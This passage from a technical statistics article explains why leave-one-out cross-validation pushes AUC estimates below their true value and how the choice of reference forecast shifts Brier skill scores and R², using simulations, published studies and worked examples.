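Each of the 20 temporary models in the example gives a constant forecast, so each would have an AUC of 0.5 on new cases. The wrong order appears only when the analyst pools the forecasts and compares one model's forecast for an event with another model's forecast for a non-event.

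Pooling forecasts from two hospitals' models can lower the AUC in a similar way if one model's forecasts are generally higher than the other's. But that difference may help or harm the ranking, depending on which hospital has more events. In leave-one-out, the general level of the forecasts is always lower when the held-out case is an event than when it is a non-event, so the difference can only harm the ranking.

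An averaged estimate avoids the problem because it compares only cases in the same fold, whose forecasts come from the same model. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, compared pooled and averaged estimates from ten-fold cross-validation on simulated data sets of 30 cases. The only predictor was noise, and their classifier used its true distribution, so it had to estimate only the base rate from the data. The averaged AUC was 0.5, as it should be. The pooled AUC was far too low, and on random data they saw values below 0.3.

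If 15 events and 15 non-events are split at random into ten folds of three, the expected pooled AUC is about 0.21. Stratification only partly corrects the error, because a fold of three cases can't be half events. Five folds contain two events and one non-event, so their cases get a forecast of 13/27, or 48.1%. The other five contain one event and two non-events, so their cases get 14/27, or 51.9%. Ten of the 15 events therefore have the lower forecast, and ten of the 15 non-events have the higher one. Of the 225 pairs, 25 are in the right order, 100 are in the wrong order and 100 are tied, so the pooled AUC is 0.33.

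Larger folds weaken the effect but do not remove it. Austin and colleagues tested their dummy model on random data sets of 250 to 300 cases, pooling the forecasts each time. With four cases in each fold, the model's average AUC was 0.76 when half the cases were events and 0.88 when a tenth were. Even with 100 cases in each fold, it was 0.55, clearly above the true value of 0.5.

Pooling also has a milder effect. The temporary models differ in random ways as well as in their base rates, and Parker and colleagues point out that this noise moves the pooled AUC towards 0.5. It can make a good model look mediocre, but it can't push a worthless model's AUC below 0.5. The shift in the base rate can, because it moves the AUC towards 0.

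An experiment in a preprint of the paper on distributional bias supports the view that pooling causes the low AUC. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) rescaled each held-out forecast relative to the forecasts that the same temporary model made for its own fitting data, which removed differences in general level between the models. The AUC for logistic regression on random data then returned to about 0.5. They advise against using this rescaling as a general remedy because it can greatly inflate the AUC of some other models.

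Leave-one-out has no averaged estimate to fall back on, so every pair of an event and a non-event compares forecasts from two different models.

### Weak signals and few events

A real model's forecasts also depend on its predictors, and a strong predictor can outweigh the shift. Parker and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to separate the two influences. For a case with measurements $x$, the log odds of an event are

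$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}+\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ measure how common such measurements are among events and among non-events, and $q$ is the base rate. The first term on the right is the evidence from the predictors. The second has nothing to do with the individual case, but in leave-one-out it depends on the outcome of the case left out. It is $\ln[(k-1)/(n-k)]$ for a held-out event and $\ln[k/(n-k-1)]$ for a held-out non-event. The difference is

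$$\delta=\ln\frac{k}{k-1}+\ln\frac{n-k}{n-k-1}\approx\frac1k+\frac1{n-k}.$$

A held-out event ranks above a held-out non-event only if the predictors raise its log-odds by more than $\delta$ relative to the non-event's. With 5 events in 20 cases, $\delta$ is 0.29, so the predictors must make the event's odds at least 34% higher than the non-event's. If they favor the event by less than this, leave-one-out cross-validation ranks the pair in the wrong order, although any single model would rank it correctly.

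How many pairs this affects depends on how well the predictors separate the outcomes. Suppose a single predictor is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and the group means are $d$ standard deviations apart. Suppose also that the analyst knows all this and estimates only the base rate. The true AUC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the expected leave-one-out AUC is $\Phi\big((d^2-\delta)/(d\sqrt2)\big)$.

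| $d$ | True AUC | Leave-one-out, 5 events in 20 cases | Leave-one-out, 5 events in 1,000 cases | Leave-one-out, 25 events in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Leave-one-out cross-validation barely lowers a true AUC of 0.92, but it can push a true AUC of 0.64 slightly below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. The number of events matters much more than the total number of cases. Going from 20 cases to 1,000 barely helps if there are still only five events, because $\delta$ is then at least $\ln(5/4)$, or 0.22. The forecasts shift by much less with 1,000 cases, but they are also much smaller, since only one case in 200 is an event.

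Nearly all models must also estimate their weights, and the estimated AUC of a worthless one is then usually above 0. Chance patterns in the sample spread the forecasts out, so some pairs fall into the right order by luck.

The left-out case also affects the weights, so it might seem doubtful that the base rate explains everything. For linear models fitted by least squares, the shortcut that divides each case's error by $1-h$ gives an answer. With $p$ predictors, $h$ averages $(p+1)/n$. If we treat it as the same for every case, the average held-out forecast for events minus the average for non-events is

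$$\frac{R^2-h}{1-h},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the outcomes' variance that the model explains in its own fitting data. On random data, $R^2$ averages $p/(n-1)$, purely from overfitting. Putting in these averages gives exactly $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the number of predictors. That is the same gap as for the base-rate forecast. On average, then, the effect of the held-out case on the weights only cancels the overfitting, and the shift in the base rate remains.

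The expected gap is therefore the same for a model with twenty useless predictors as for one with none, but the spread of the forecasts differs. A gap of $1/(n-1)$ changes the order of few pairs if twenty useless predictors scatter the forecasts widely, but almost all pairs if the forecasts are nearly constant.

### Shrinkage makes the bias worse

Shrinkage brings forecasts closer to the base rate. Ridge regression does this by penalizing large weights on the predictors, but it normally doesn't penalize the constant term, which sets the general level of the forecasts. The differences between cases therefore get smaller, while the gap between forecasts made with an event left out and those made with a non-event left out stays about the same.

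In the sample with 5 events in 20 cases, suppose that the measurements of one event put its forecast 6 percentage points above the base rate, and that one non-event has average measurements. The held-out forecasts are $21.1+6=27.1\%$ for the event and 26.3% for the non-event, so the pair is in the right order. If shrinkage halves the effect of the measurements, the event's forecast falls to 24.1%, below the non-event's 26.3%. Each temporary model still puts the event 3 points above the non-event, but the held-out forecasts are now in the wrong order, which lowers the AUC.

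Geroldinger and colleagues show this on an artificial data set of the same size. They drew 20 values of a single predictor and labeled five at random as events. The leave-one-out AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression. With one predictor, shrinkage can change the order of a model's forecasts only by making them all equal or reversing the sign of the weight, so the difference between 0.17 and 0 is weak evidence of which model ranks new cases better.

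The bias also depends on whether the method uses the base rate. Parker and colleagues compared two classifiers that differed only in that one ignored the base rate and assigned each case to the group with the nearer mean. That classifier showed no significant bias. The other's pooled AUC was too low, but the two classifiers had equal AUCs once every fitting set had the same base rate.

### Discoveries in climate research and biology

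Researchers in several fields have encountered this problem, often unaware that others had already described it. In climate forecasting, Barnston and van den Dool (1993), in *A Degeneracy in Cross-Validated Skill in Regression-Based Forecasts*, tested regression models by withholding each case in turn and found highly negative skill where a value near zero would have been more reasonable. Their main score, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, divides by the spread of the forecasts, so it magnifies the small negative bias that withholding a case produces. The held-out values of the base-rate forecast hardly vary, so even a tiny bias produces a correlation of −1.

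The problem became serious when the relationship in the full sample was too weak to be statistically significant, as it often is in climate prediction. The formula for the average gap gives roughly the same boundary. With 30 years of data and one predictor, $h$ averages $2/30$, so the held-out forecasts correlate positively with the outcomes only if the full-sample correlation is stronger than about 0.26. Statistical significance at the 5% level requires a correlation of 0.36.

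In *Consolidation of Multimodel Forecasts by Ridge Regression*, Peña and van den Dool (2008) cross-validated climate forecasts by withholding three years at a time instead of one, partly to reduce this effect.

Machine-learning researchers first noticed a related problem with accuracy, which Parker and colleagues credit Ron Kohavi with describing in 1995. If ten of 20 cases are events and the predictors are useless, a model can do no better than predict the more common outcome. Leaving out an event leaves nine events and ten non-events, so the model predicts a non-event. Leaving out a non-event makes it predict an event. Every prediction is wrong, and the estimated accuracy is 0% instead of 50%.

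This happens only when the outcomes are almost equally common, so most researchers ignored it. With 5 events in 20 cases, for example, the majority is the same whichever case is left out, so accuracy is unaffected. But Parker and colleagues showed that the pooled AUC is biased at every base rate, and more so when the outcomes are unbalanced. The AUC had seemed even safer than accuracy because it does not depend on the base rate in the test set, but the forecasts it ranks depend on the base rate in the fitting set, which causes the bias.

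They were interested in predicting the course of a disease from the activity of thousands of genes, where patients are few and signals are weak. One of their data sets had 98 breast cancer patients, 52 of whom developed distant metastases within five years. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the boundary that best separates two groups, and drew random subsets of the patients to see how sample size affected the results. The pooled AUCs from leave-one-out and ordinary ten-fold cross-validation were too low, but the averaged AUCs did not have this downward bias.

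In a test with the patients' outcomes shuffled at random, so that the true AUC was 0.5, the downward bias depended strongly on the version of the classifier. With 50 patients, the bias was small for a linear boundary. It was larger than the AUC's standard error of about 0.08 for a flexible version that tends to predict the majority outcome when data are scarce. An analyst could mistake such a low AUC for a real pattern with its sign reversed.

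Two years later, Airola and four colleagues compared AUC estimators for small samples. Geroldinger and colleagues cite this comparison as part of the earlier evidence that leave-one-out is biased. A later simulation study by Airola's group, *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, found that many standard forms of cross-validation had extensive bias or variance when used to estimate the AUC. Leave-pair-out cross-validation, which compares only forecasts from the same model, was almost unbiased.

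### How large the bias is

Geroldinger and colleagues measured the bias for three ways of fitting a logistic regression. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. Firth's method adds a mild penalty that makes the weights less biased in small samples. Ridge regression adds a stronger penalty. The researchers chose its size using a version of Akaike's information criterion, which balances a model's fit against its complexity. Each model had one binary, one ordinal and three continuous predictors.

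Their twelve scenarios combined samples of 50 or 100 cases, base rates of 25% or 50%, and predictors with strong, weak or no effects. The models' average true AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.684 across the scenarios, so even models with strong predictors discriminated only modestly.

Geroldinger and colleagues found that leave-one-out had the largest bias and root mean squared difference of the methods they compared for estimating the AUC. In the worst scenario, the ridge estimates were 0.274 too low on average. Since no scenario had a true average AUC above 0.684, the average estimate there was at most 0.41, which made ridge regression look worse than guessing. The other two methods had a bias of roughly 0.07 in that scenario. Leave-one-out differed less from the other ways of estimating the AUC when samples were larger, effects were stronger, and there were equal numbers of events and non-events.

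They also applied the three methods to data on 198 people from a county in Virginia, 29 of whom had diabetes. The predictors were sex and the ratio of waist to hip circumference. Leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.54 for maximum likelihood and for Firth's method, and 0.468 for ridge regression. Repeated five-fold cross-validation, leave-pair-out and two bootstrap methods all gave similar AUCs for the three models, so it would be wrong to conclude from the leave-one-out result that ridge regression had ruined a weak but useful model. Here the base rate shifts by only 1/197, or half a percentage point.

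Austin and colleagues found much larger errors on random data. They generated data sets of at least 250 cases with 20 random predictors and base rates from 10% to 90%, and scored three kinds of model by leave-one-out cross-validation. The true AUC was always 0.5.

| Model | Mean leave-one-out AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.08 |
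| Five nearest neighbors | 0.48 | 0.04 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, and the nearest-neighbor method uses the outcomes of the five most similar cases. Forecasts from both were farther from the base rate than those from the penalized logistic regression, though the data sets for the random forest had only 100 cases. Varying the penalty confirmed that shrinkage was lowering the AUC. With the weakest penalty, the logistic regression had a mean AUC of 0.48, and with strong penalties its AUC was always 0.

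The bias is worst for random data, because there is no signal to outweigh the shift. In further simulations by Austin and colleagues, it shrank as the signal became stronger. They also took 49 real data sets from a public repository, cut each to 50 cases and compared ordinary leave-one-out with a version that keeps the base rate the same in every fitting set. The median AUC was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with the rebalanced version. The true AUCs for these data sets are unknown, so the higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. But ordinary leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0 for several data sets, which means that every pair was ranked wrongly, and it seems unlikely that ordinary predictors would do this in several unrelated data sets. With rebalancing, no AUC was below 0.4.

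Austin and colleagues then reduced the predictors in each data set to two summary variables, which left the models with less information and brought their forecasts closer to the base rate. A quarter of the data sets had a leave-one-out AUC of 0.06 or less. Rebalancing raised this lower quartile to 0.54.

For models that already predict fairly well, the bias can be negligible. Austin and colleagues repeated four published medical analyses that had used leave-one-out.

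| What the model predicts | Leave-one-out AUC | AUC after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome (gradient boosting) | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome (XGBoost) | 0.796 | 0.817 |

None of these differences would change a reader's general impression of a model. The comparison between the two chronic fatigue models is less robust. When the base rate is constant, the better model's apparent advantage shrinks by about two thirds, from 0.022 to 0.007.

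Parker and colleagues concede that an AUC estimate that is too low may do less harm than one that is too high, but they point out that it can still lead researchers to reject a useful model or overlook a small group of genes that really does predict a disease. The bias also distorts comparisons between models, because it is not the same for all of them.

In one of Parker and colleagues' simulations, with 50 cases and ten predictors, a support vector machine with a linear boundary and a weak penalty was clearly better than one with a curved boundary. But ordinary ten-fold cross-validation with pooled forecasts ranked the curved one higher over a wide range of base rates.

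### Choosing too little shrinkage

The bias is most harmful when analysts use the leave-one-out AUC to decide how strongly to penalize a model. They typically try a range of penalties, compute a cross-validated score for each and keep the one that scores best. A stronger penalty increases shrinkage, which makes the bias worse, so the estimated AUC can fall as the penalty rises even if the true AUC stays the same or improves.

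Geroldinger and colleagues showed this with six artificial data sets of 50 cases each, in which no predictor had any effect. They fitted 96 ridge models to each data set, with penalties from very weak to very strong. All the models had an AUC close to 0.5 on 100,000 new cases, but the leave-one-out AUC was higher for models with weaker penalties.

The immunotherapy data show the same tendency in a real problem. Austin and colleagues tried 13 penalties for a logistic regression that predicted which patients would have side effects. The leave-one-out AUC was highest, at 0.817, for penalty strengths between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$. When rebalancing kept the base rate constant, the best AUC was 0.845, for strengths between $10^{2}$ and $10^{5}$, at least ten thousand times as strong. Some heavily penalized models had a leave-one-out AUC of 0 although they were among the best after rebalancing.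 The value of 0.845 is probably a little too high, because it is the best of 13 results on the same patients, but that does not explain why the best penalties differ so much between the two methods.

Nested cross-validation, a common safeguard against that kind of optimism, doesn't stop leave-one-out from pushing the AUC down. It chooses the penalty in an inner round of cross-validation that excludes the held-out case, and uses the outer round only to score the result. When Austin and colleagues tried it on random data sets of 50 cases with leave-one-out as the outer round, the AUC was significantly below 0.5 whether the inner round was leave-one-out or five-fold. A five-fold inner round may choose a better penalty, but the outer round still pools forecasts from models with different base rates.

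Too little shrinkage may hardly affect how well the final model ranks new cases, since models with different penalties often put them in nearly the same order. It is more likely to make the probabilities less accurate, because small samples tend to produce forecasts that are too extreme, and shrinkage counteracts this. In Geroldinger and colleagues' simulations, ridge regression had the best true Brier score in eleven of the twelve scenarios. It also had the highest average AUC, by a small margin, whenever the predictors had any effect. The leave-one-out AUC was more biased against ridge regression than against either of the other two methods.

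## What leave-one-out cross-validation does to the Brier skill score

Leave-one-out cross-validation lowers the AUC because forecasts from different temporary models are ranked against one another. The Brier score compares each forecast only with that case's own outcome, so a tiny shift in the forecasts changes it only slightly, and its leave-one-out estimate is nearly unbiased. The Brier skill score also depends on a reference forecast, which analysts compute in different ways. With 20 cases, the choice of reference can change the skill score of the same forecasts by more than 0.1.

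### Why the Brier score is nearly unbiased

If the cases are independent draws from one population, each held-out case is a new case for the model fitted to the other $n-1$. Its expected squared error therefore equals the average true Brier score of models fitted to $n-1$ cases. The mean of the $n$ squared errors has the same expected value. The errors are correlated, but this affects only the spread of the mean.

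Arlot and Celisse (2009) state in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that, for any score that averages over single cases, the expected cross-validation estimate depends only on the size of the fitting sets. The bias is the difference between the true score at that size and the true score with all $n$ cases. It usually makes the model look slightly worse than it is, since most methods improve with more data.

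Leave-one-out cross-validation fits each model to one case fewer than the full sample. A linear model with five predictors fitted to $N$ cases has an expected squared error of roughly $1+6/N$ times the noise variance. With a sample of 50, leave-one-out fits to 49 cases and overstates the error of the full-sample model by about 0.2% of the noise variance. Five-fold cross-validation fits to 40 cases and overstates it by 3%.

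The effect is larger for models that are still improving quickly as data are added. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, simulated data with 1,000 predictors, ten of which affected the outcome. When those ten had strong effects, the cross-validated errors were too high in the larger samples. They used nested ten-fold cross-validation, which fits each model to only 80% of the cases, and more folds would reduce the bias.

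For the base-rate forecast, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. With $k$ events in the sample and a base rate of $q=k/n$, the errors for a held-out event and a held-out non-event are

$$1-\frac{k-1}{n-1}=\frac{n}{n-1}(1-q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k}{n-1}=\frac{n}{n-1}\,q.$$

Each is $n/(n-1)$ times the error of the full-sample base rate, whose Brier score is $q(1-q)$. The leave-one-out estimate is therefore

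$$BS_{\text{LOO}}=\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2q(1-q).$$

Now let $\pi$ be the population's base rate. On average, $q(1-q)$ is $(n-1)/n$ times $\pi(1-\pi)$, so the expected estimate is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,\pi(1-\pi)=\left(1+\frac1{n-1}\right)\pi(1-\pi).$$

On average, the leave-one-out Brier score of the base-rate forecast equals the expected score on new cases of a base rate estimated from $n-1$ cases. A forecaster who knew the population base rate $\pi$ would have an expected score of $\pi(1-\pi)$, and estimating $\pi$ from $n-1$ cases adds the variance of the estimate, $\pi(1-\pi)/(n-1)$. The only bias comes from using $n-1$ cases instead of $n$, and it equals $\pi(1-\pi)/[n(n-1)]$. With 20 cases and a population base rate of 25%, the bias is 0.0005.

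In the sample with 5 events in 20 cases, the held-out forecasts are 21.1% for events and 26.3% for non-events. Their Brier score is 0.208, against 0.1875 for the full-sample base rate. The shift that puts every event below every non-event therefore raises the Brier score too, but this increase corrects a real error. The full-sample base rate includes each case's own outcome, which pulls it slightly towards that outcome, and a genuine forecast could not have this advantage.

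Geroldinger and colleagues confirmed that leave-one-out estimates of the Brier score are nearly unbiased for fitted models. In nine of their twelve scenarios, leave-one-out had the smallest bias of the four methods they compared, for all three ways of fitting the logistic regression. The other methods were repeated five-fold cross-validation and two kinds of bootstrap. Total error, which includes random scatter, differed little between the methods, so low bias alone isn't a strong reason to choose leave-one-out.

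None of this holds if the held-out case has influenced the model in some other way. Tippett describes a real forecasting procedure where this happened. The researchers used all the years to pick the most skillful members of a set of 40 climate simulations before cross-validating a regression on the chosen members. The cross-validated correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.84. When Tippett ran the same procedure 1,000 times on random numbers, the correlation averaged 0.8.

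### Three references for the same forecasts

Many analysts compute the skill score by dividing the leave-one-out Brier score by $q(1-q)$, with $q$ taken from the full sample. For the base-rate forecast this gives

$$BSS=1-\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2=-\frac{2n-1}{(n-1)^2},$$

whatever the number of events, as long as the sample contains both outcomes. A base-rate forecast compared with a base-rate forecast ought to have a skill of 0, which is the check that Hamill and Juras recommend for any skill score. This calculation fails it.

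| Cases | Against the full-sample base rate | Against the population's base rate (average) | Against the leave-one-out base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.235 | −0.111 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.108 | −0.053 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.020 | −0.010 | 0 |

About half of the negative skill against the full-sample base rate is real, because a base rate estimated from $n-1$ cases predicts new cases less well than the population's base rate does. The true skill of the estimate is $-1/(n-1)$. The other half comes from the reference, because the full-sample base rate fits the sample's outcomes better than the population's base rate does.

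To get the leave-one-out reference, the analyst forecasts each case with the base rate of the other $n-1$ and computes the Brier score of those forecasts. The base-rate forecast then has a skill of exactly 0 in every sample, since the model and the reference are the same. No new fitting is needed to convert a published score:

$$BSS_{\text{LOO ref}}=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^2\left(1-BSS_{\text{full ref}}\right).$$

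With 20 cases, a Brier skill score of −0.05 against the full-sample base rate becomes +0.05 against the leave-one-out base rate. Any score between −0.108 and 0 becomes positive.

The right reference forecast depends on the question. The leave-one-out base rate is suitable for testing whether using the predictors is better than estimating a base rate from the same few cases. If a long-run rate is available from elsewhere, the model should be compared with that rate instead. No one could have used the full-sample base rate as a forecast. It is still useful for describing how much of the variation in the sample the held-out forecasts account for, but a skill score of 0 then doesn't separate useful models from useless ones.

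Hawinkel and colleagues propose something close to the leave-one-out reference. They work with numerical outcomes and the cross-validated $R^2$, which is one minus the model's squared error divided by that of the mean. For outcomes coded 0 and 1 the mean is the base rate, so this $R^2$ is the Brier skill score. Their reference is the expected error, on new cases, of a mean estimated from all $n$ cases. In the notation used here, that means dividing by

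$$\frac{n+1}{n-1}\,q(1-q).$$

Suppose the reference score is the expected squared error from using the base rate of all $n$ cases to forecast a new case. The leave-one-out base-rate forecast then has a skill of $-1/(n^2-1)$, or −0.0025 with 20 cases, because the reference uses one more case than each temporary model. In simulations with one predictor and 20 to 100 cases, the leave-one-out estimate of skill was unbiased when the squared errors from all folds were pooled before dividing the model's total by the reference's.

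These differences are usually smaller than the random error. Hawinkel and colleagues also predicted ten traits of rapeseed and maize plants from gene activity, with about 60 plants of each species. The standard errors of $R^2$ ranged from 0.07 to 0.29, while switching the reference from the full-sample mean to the leave-one-out mean would change an $R^2$ near zero by only 0.03. But the error from the reference always has the same sign, so it doesn't average out over many small studies. It matters most for weak models, where the analyst often mainly wants to know whether the skill is above or below zero.

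### When negative skill is real

A leave-one-out skill score can also be negative because the model really is worse than the base rate. This is the normal fate of a model with useless predictors, since fitting their weights adds noise to the forecasts. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derived a formula for the expected leave-one-out $R^2$ of a linear model fitted by least squares. If none of the $p$ predictors has any effect and no case has an unusually strong influence on the fit, it reduces to

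$$1-\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n}{n-p-1}.$$

With no predictors, this is the value for the base-rate forecast, $-(2n-1)/(n-1)^2$. For 50 cases, the formula gives the following skill scores.

| Useless predictors | Against the full-sample mean | Against the leave-one-out mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| 10 | −0.31 | −0.26 |

The right-hand column is what fitting the useless predictors costs. It soon becomes much larger than anything the reference can explain.

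Tipton intends the formula for planning studies, and uses it to calculate how strong the predictors must be before a model can be expected to "beat the sample mean". The required strength is slightly too high because the formula uses the mean of the full sample. A model that only matches that mean already does better than a mean estimated from the other $n-1$ cases.

The choice of reference hardly matters in larger samples. Tipton reanalyzed data on 620 people, predicting how sociable they were from records of their smartphone use. A least-squares model with 100 predictors had a leave-one-out $R^2$ of −0.171. The choice of reference accounts for only about −0.003 of that, so the model did predict worse than the mean. Its forecasts still had a correlation of 0.24 with the outcomes. They put people in a sensible order but were far too spread out. Ridge regression, which shrinks the forecasts,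 had an $R^2$ of 0.079 and a correlation of 0.28. The negative leave-one-out $R^2$ correctly reflected the least-squares model's poor calibration, which a measure of ranking would have missed.

### An R² of −8 in a psychology experiment

A recent dispute in psychology shows how much a badly chosen reference can distort results. In *Figuring Out Figure 1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simmons (2026) examined a published chart of cross-validated $R^2$ values. The data came from 15 laboratories that had repeated an experiment on sunk costs. Participants imagined that they had either bought or been given a ticket to a football game on a freezing day, and rated on a nine-point scale how likely they were to go. The only predictor was whether they had paid for the ticket.

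All 15 laboratories had found a statistically significant effect. The median $R^2$ was 0.051 on the fitting data but −0.128 in ten-fold cross-validation. The explanation given with the chart is overfitting, which would be odd for a model with a single yes-or-no predictor.

Simmons traced the worst result, an $R^2$ of −0.881 from 113 participants in Istanbul, mostly to one fold with an $R^2$ of −8.077. The model for that fold was ordinary. It predicted a rating of 6.39 for a free ticket and 1.19 points more for a paid one, close to the 6.66 and 1.15 from the model for another fold, whose $R^2$ was 0.019. But the 11 people in the bad fold happened to give high ratings. None was below 7, and their mean was 8.73, compared with 6.91 for everyone else.

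The software had used the mean of the 11 held-out ratings as the reference. No forecaster could have known that mean, and its squared error was tiny because the ratings varied so little around it. The full-sample base rate has the same fault in a milder form, because each outcome makes up only $1/n$ of it, compared with $1/11$ of the mean in a fold of 11.

This is enough to explain a typical value in the chart. Suppose that the outcomes are normally distributed and a forecaster knows their true mean exactly. The forecaster's expected $R^2$, measured against the mean of a fold of $m$ cases, is $-1/(m-3)$, which is −0.125 for a fold of 11. The forecaster has estimated nothing, so overfitting cannot explain the negative value.

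Pooling the squared errors of all ten folds before dividing, with the full-sample mean as the reference, raised the median skill score from −0.128 to −0.031 and the lowest from −0.881 to −0.151. Using the full-sample mean still lowers the score somewhat. In a sample of 113, forecasting each fold with the mean of the other folds would score about −0.02. The mean of a larger fold has less of an unfair advantage as a reference, so using three folds instead of ten raised the Istanbul score to 0.027 without pooling, even though each model had fewer cases to learn from.

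Simmons also compared the errors on held-out and fitting data and found them nearly identical. In 13 of the 15 samples, the root mean squared error was slightly smaller on the held-out data. With least squares, this can't happen if the errors are pooled. It presumably comes from averaging the root mean squared errors of small folds, because an average of square roots is lower than the square root of the average. The mean absolute errors don't have this problem. They were larger on held-out data by at most 0.06 points on the nine-point scale, which supports Simmons's conclusion that overfitting was negligible.

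Hawinkel and colleagues had found the same problem in simulations. When they computed $R^2$ in each fold, using the fold's own variance as the reference, and averaged the results, the estimate varied widely and was much too low in small samples. Some of the bias remained with 100 cases.

Averaging the skill score over folds is even worse for yes-or-no events. In a fold without events, the base rate is 0, so forecasting that base rate gives a Brier score of 0, and the skill score divides by this number. In leave-one-out, every fold has a single case and therefore a base rate of 0 or 1, so the division by zero occurs in every fold. The analyst must instead pool the forecasts from all folds before computing the skill score.

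Another common formula for $R^2$ squares the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which hides the problem without solving it. Simmons notes that caret, a popular package for the programming language R, uses this formula in each fold, so its $R^2$ is never negative. Applying the formula to pooled leave-one-out forecasts would give the base-rate forecast a perfect score of 1, because that forecast's correlation with the outcomes is −1.

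### Is zero the right answer for random data?

Austin and colleagues tested whether the shift in the fitting data's mean also affects $R^2$. They generated random numerical outcomes and random predictors, and fitted linear models with a ridge penalty. The median leave-one-out $R^2$ was −0.016. Rebalancing, which drops another case from each fitting set to bring its mean back towards the full-sample mean, raised it to −0.009. They assumed a correct evaluation would give 0, so they described −0.009 as closer to the truth but still too low.

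The assumption is reasonable for the AUC, because a worthless model ranks new cases at random and its true AUC is 0.5 however badly it overfits. But its true $R^2$ is below 0 unless it always forecasts the population mean. Hawinkel and colleagues make this point about permutation tests, in which researchers shuffle the outcomes to see what score a worthless model would get. The expected $R^2$ is negative, but its exact value is unknown.

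The simulated data sets had 250 cases or slightly more. If the penalty had been strong enough to make every model forecast the mean of its fitting data, the leave-one-out $R^2$ would have been −0.008, half the observed value. The other half therefore comes from fitting 20 useless predictors. The penalty keeps this effect small. By Tipton's formula, an ordinary least-squares fit would have scored about −0.10.

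For the same fitted model, the true $R^2$ is about −0.012 against the population's mean and −0.008 against a mean estimated from the same number of cases. The rebalanced figure of −0.009 is therefore almost exactly right for comparing the model with an estimated mean, and is not evidence of remaining bias.

The paper also compares ordinary and rebalanced leave-one-out on 19 real data sets, each cut to 50 cases. With all the predictors, the median $R^2$ was 0.44 for both methods. With only two summary variables, it was 0.15 for ordinary leave-one-out and 0.17 after rebalancing. Keeping the ordinary forecasts and dividing their error by the error of the leave-one-out mean would raise the 0.15 to 0.18. So for $R^2$, and hence for the Brier skill score, changing the reference can have as much effect as rebalancing, and it doesn't remove any data from the fitting sets.

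### Smooth scores and rankings

In the thread *Recent paper* on the forum for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, a user asked what the findings of Austin and colleagues meant in practice. The statistician Aki Vehtari replied that the problem had been known for a long time. He said the bias is smaller for smooth scores calculated separately for each case, such as the log score (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened), and can be larger for accuracy or the AUC.

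The base-rate forecast for 5 events in 20 cases confirms this. The log score here is negated, so lower is better, as with the Brier score.

| Measure | Full-sample base rate | Leave-one-out base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.188 | 0.208 |
| Log score, sign reversed | 0.562 | 0.619 |
| Discrimination slope | 0 | −0.053 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0 |

The Brier and log scores get worse by about a tenth, and most of that is the correction cross-validation is supposed to make. The discrimination slope compares cases with one another, as the AUC does, and Geroldinger and colleagues found that leave-one-out underestimates it. But the slope measures the size of the difference between forecasts, so a shift of 5 percentage points changes it by only 0.05, while the same shift takes the AUC from 0.5 to 0.

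Vehtari adds that two models tested on the same data are likely to have similar biases in their log scores, so the biases mostly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. He had not run extensive simulations, but in his experience any remaining bias is far smaller than the uncertainty of the comparison. The argument also applies to the Brier score. Fitting to 49 cases instead of 50 lowers the skill score of a linear model with five predictors, measured against a base-rate forecast, by only about 0.002.

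The choice of reference can change whether a model's skill score is above zero, but not which of two models ranks higher. An analyst who includes the leave-one-out base-rate forecast among the competing models can tell from the Brier scores alone which of the others beat it.

### A disagreement caused by leave-one-out

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients, 35 of whom developed a complication, and wants to compare two ways of forecasting the complication.

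- **The hospital's own model** divides patients by a blood test and forecasts the share of events in each group. Of the 50 patients with a high result, 25 had the complication, and of the 50 with a low result, 10 did. The forecasts for new patients are therefore 50% and 20%.
- **A published rule** divides patients by age and always forecasts 40% for older patients and 30% for younger ones. Of the 50 older patients, 20 had the complication, and of the 50 younger ones, 15 did.

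To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that these shares are also the true ones in the population. Both sets of forecasts are then perfectly calibrated, and the hospital's model is better by either score, with a true AUC of 0.66 and a true skill of 0.10 against the population's base rate of 35%. The published rule has a true AUC of 0.55 and a true skill of 0.01.

Leave-one-out doesn't change the published rule's forecasts, because nobody refits the rule. The hospital model's forecast in the high group becomes 24/49, or 49.0%, for a held-out event and 25/49, or 51.0%, for a held-out non-event. In the low group, the forecasts become 18.4% and 20.4%, respectively.

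There are $35\times65=2{,}275$ pairs of an event and a non-event. In 1,025 of them, both patients are in the same blood-test group, so the hospital's final model gives them the same forecast, and the pair is a tie that counts as half. In leave-one-out, these pairs are all in the wrong order and count as zero. Only the 1,000 pairs of an event from the high group and a non-event from the low group are still in the right order, so the AUC falls to $1{,}000/2{,}275$, or 0.44.

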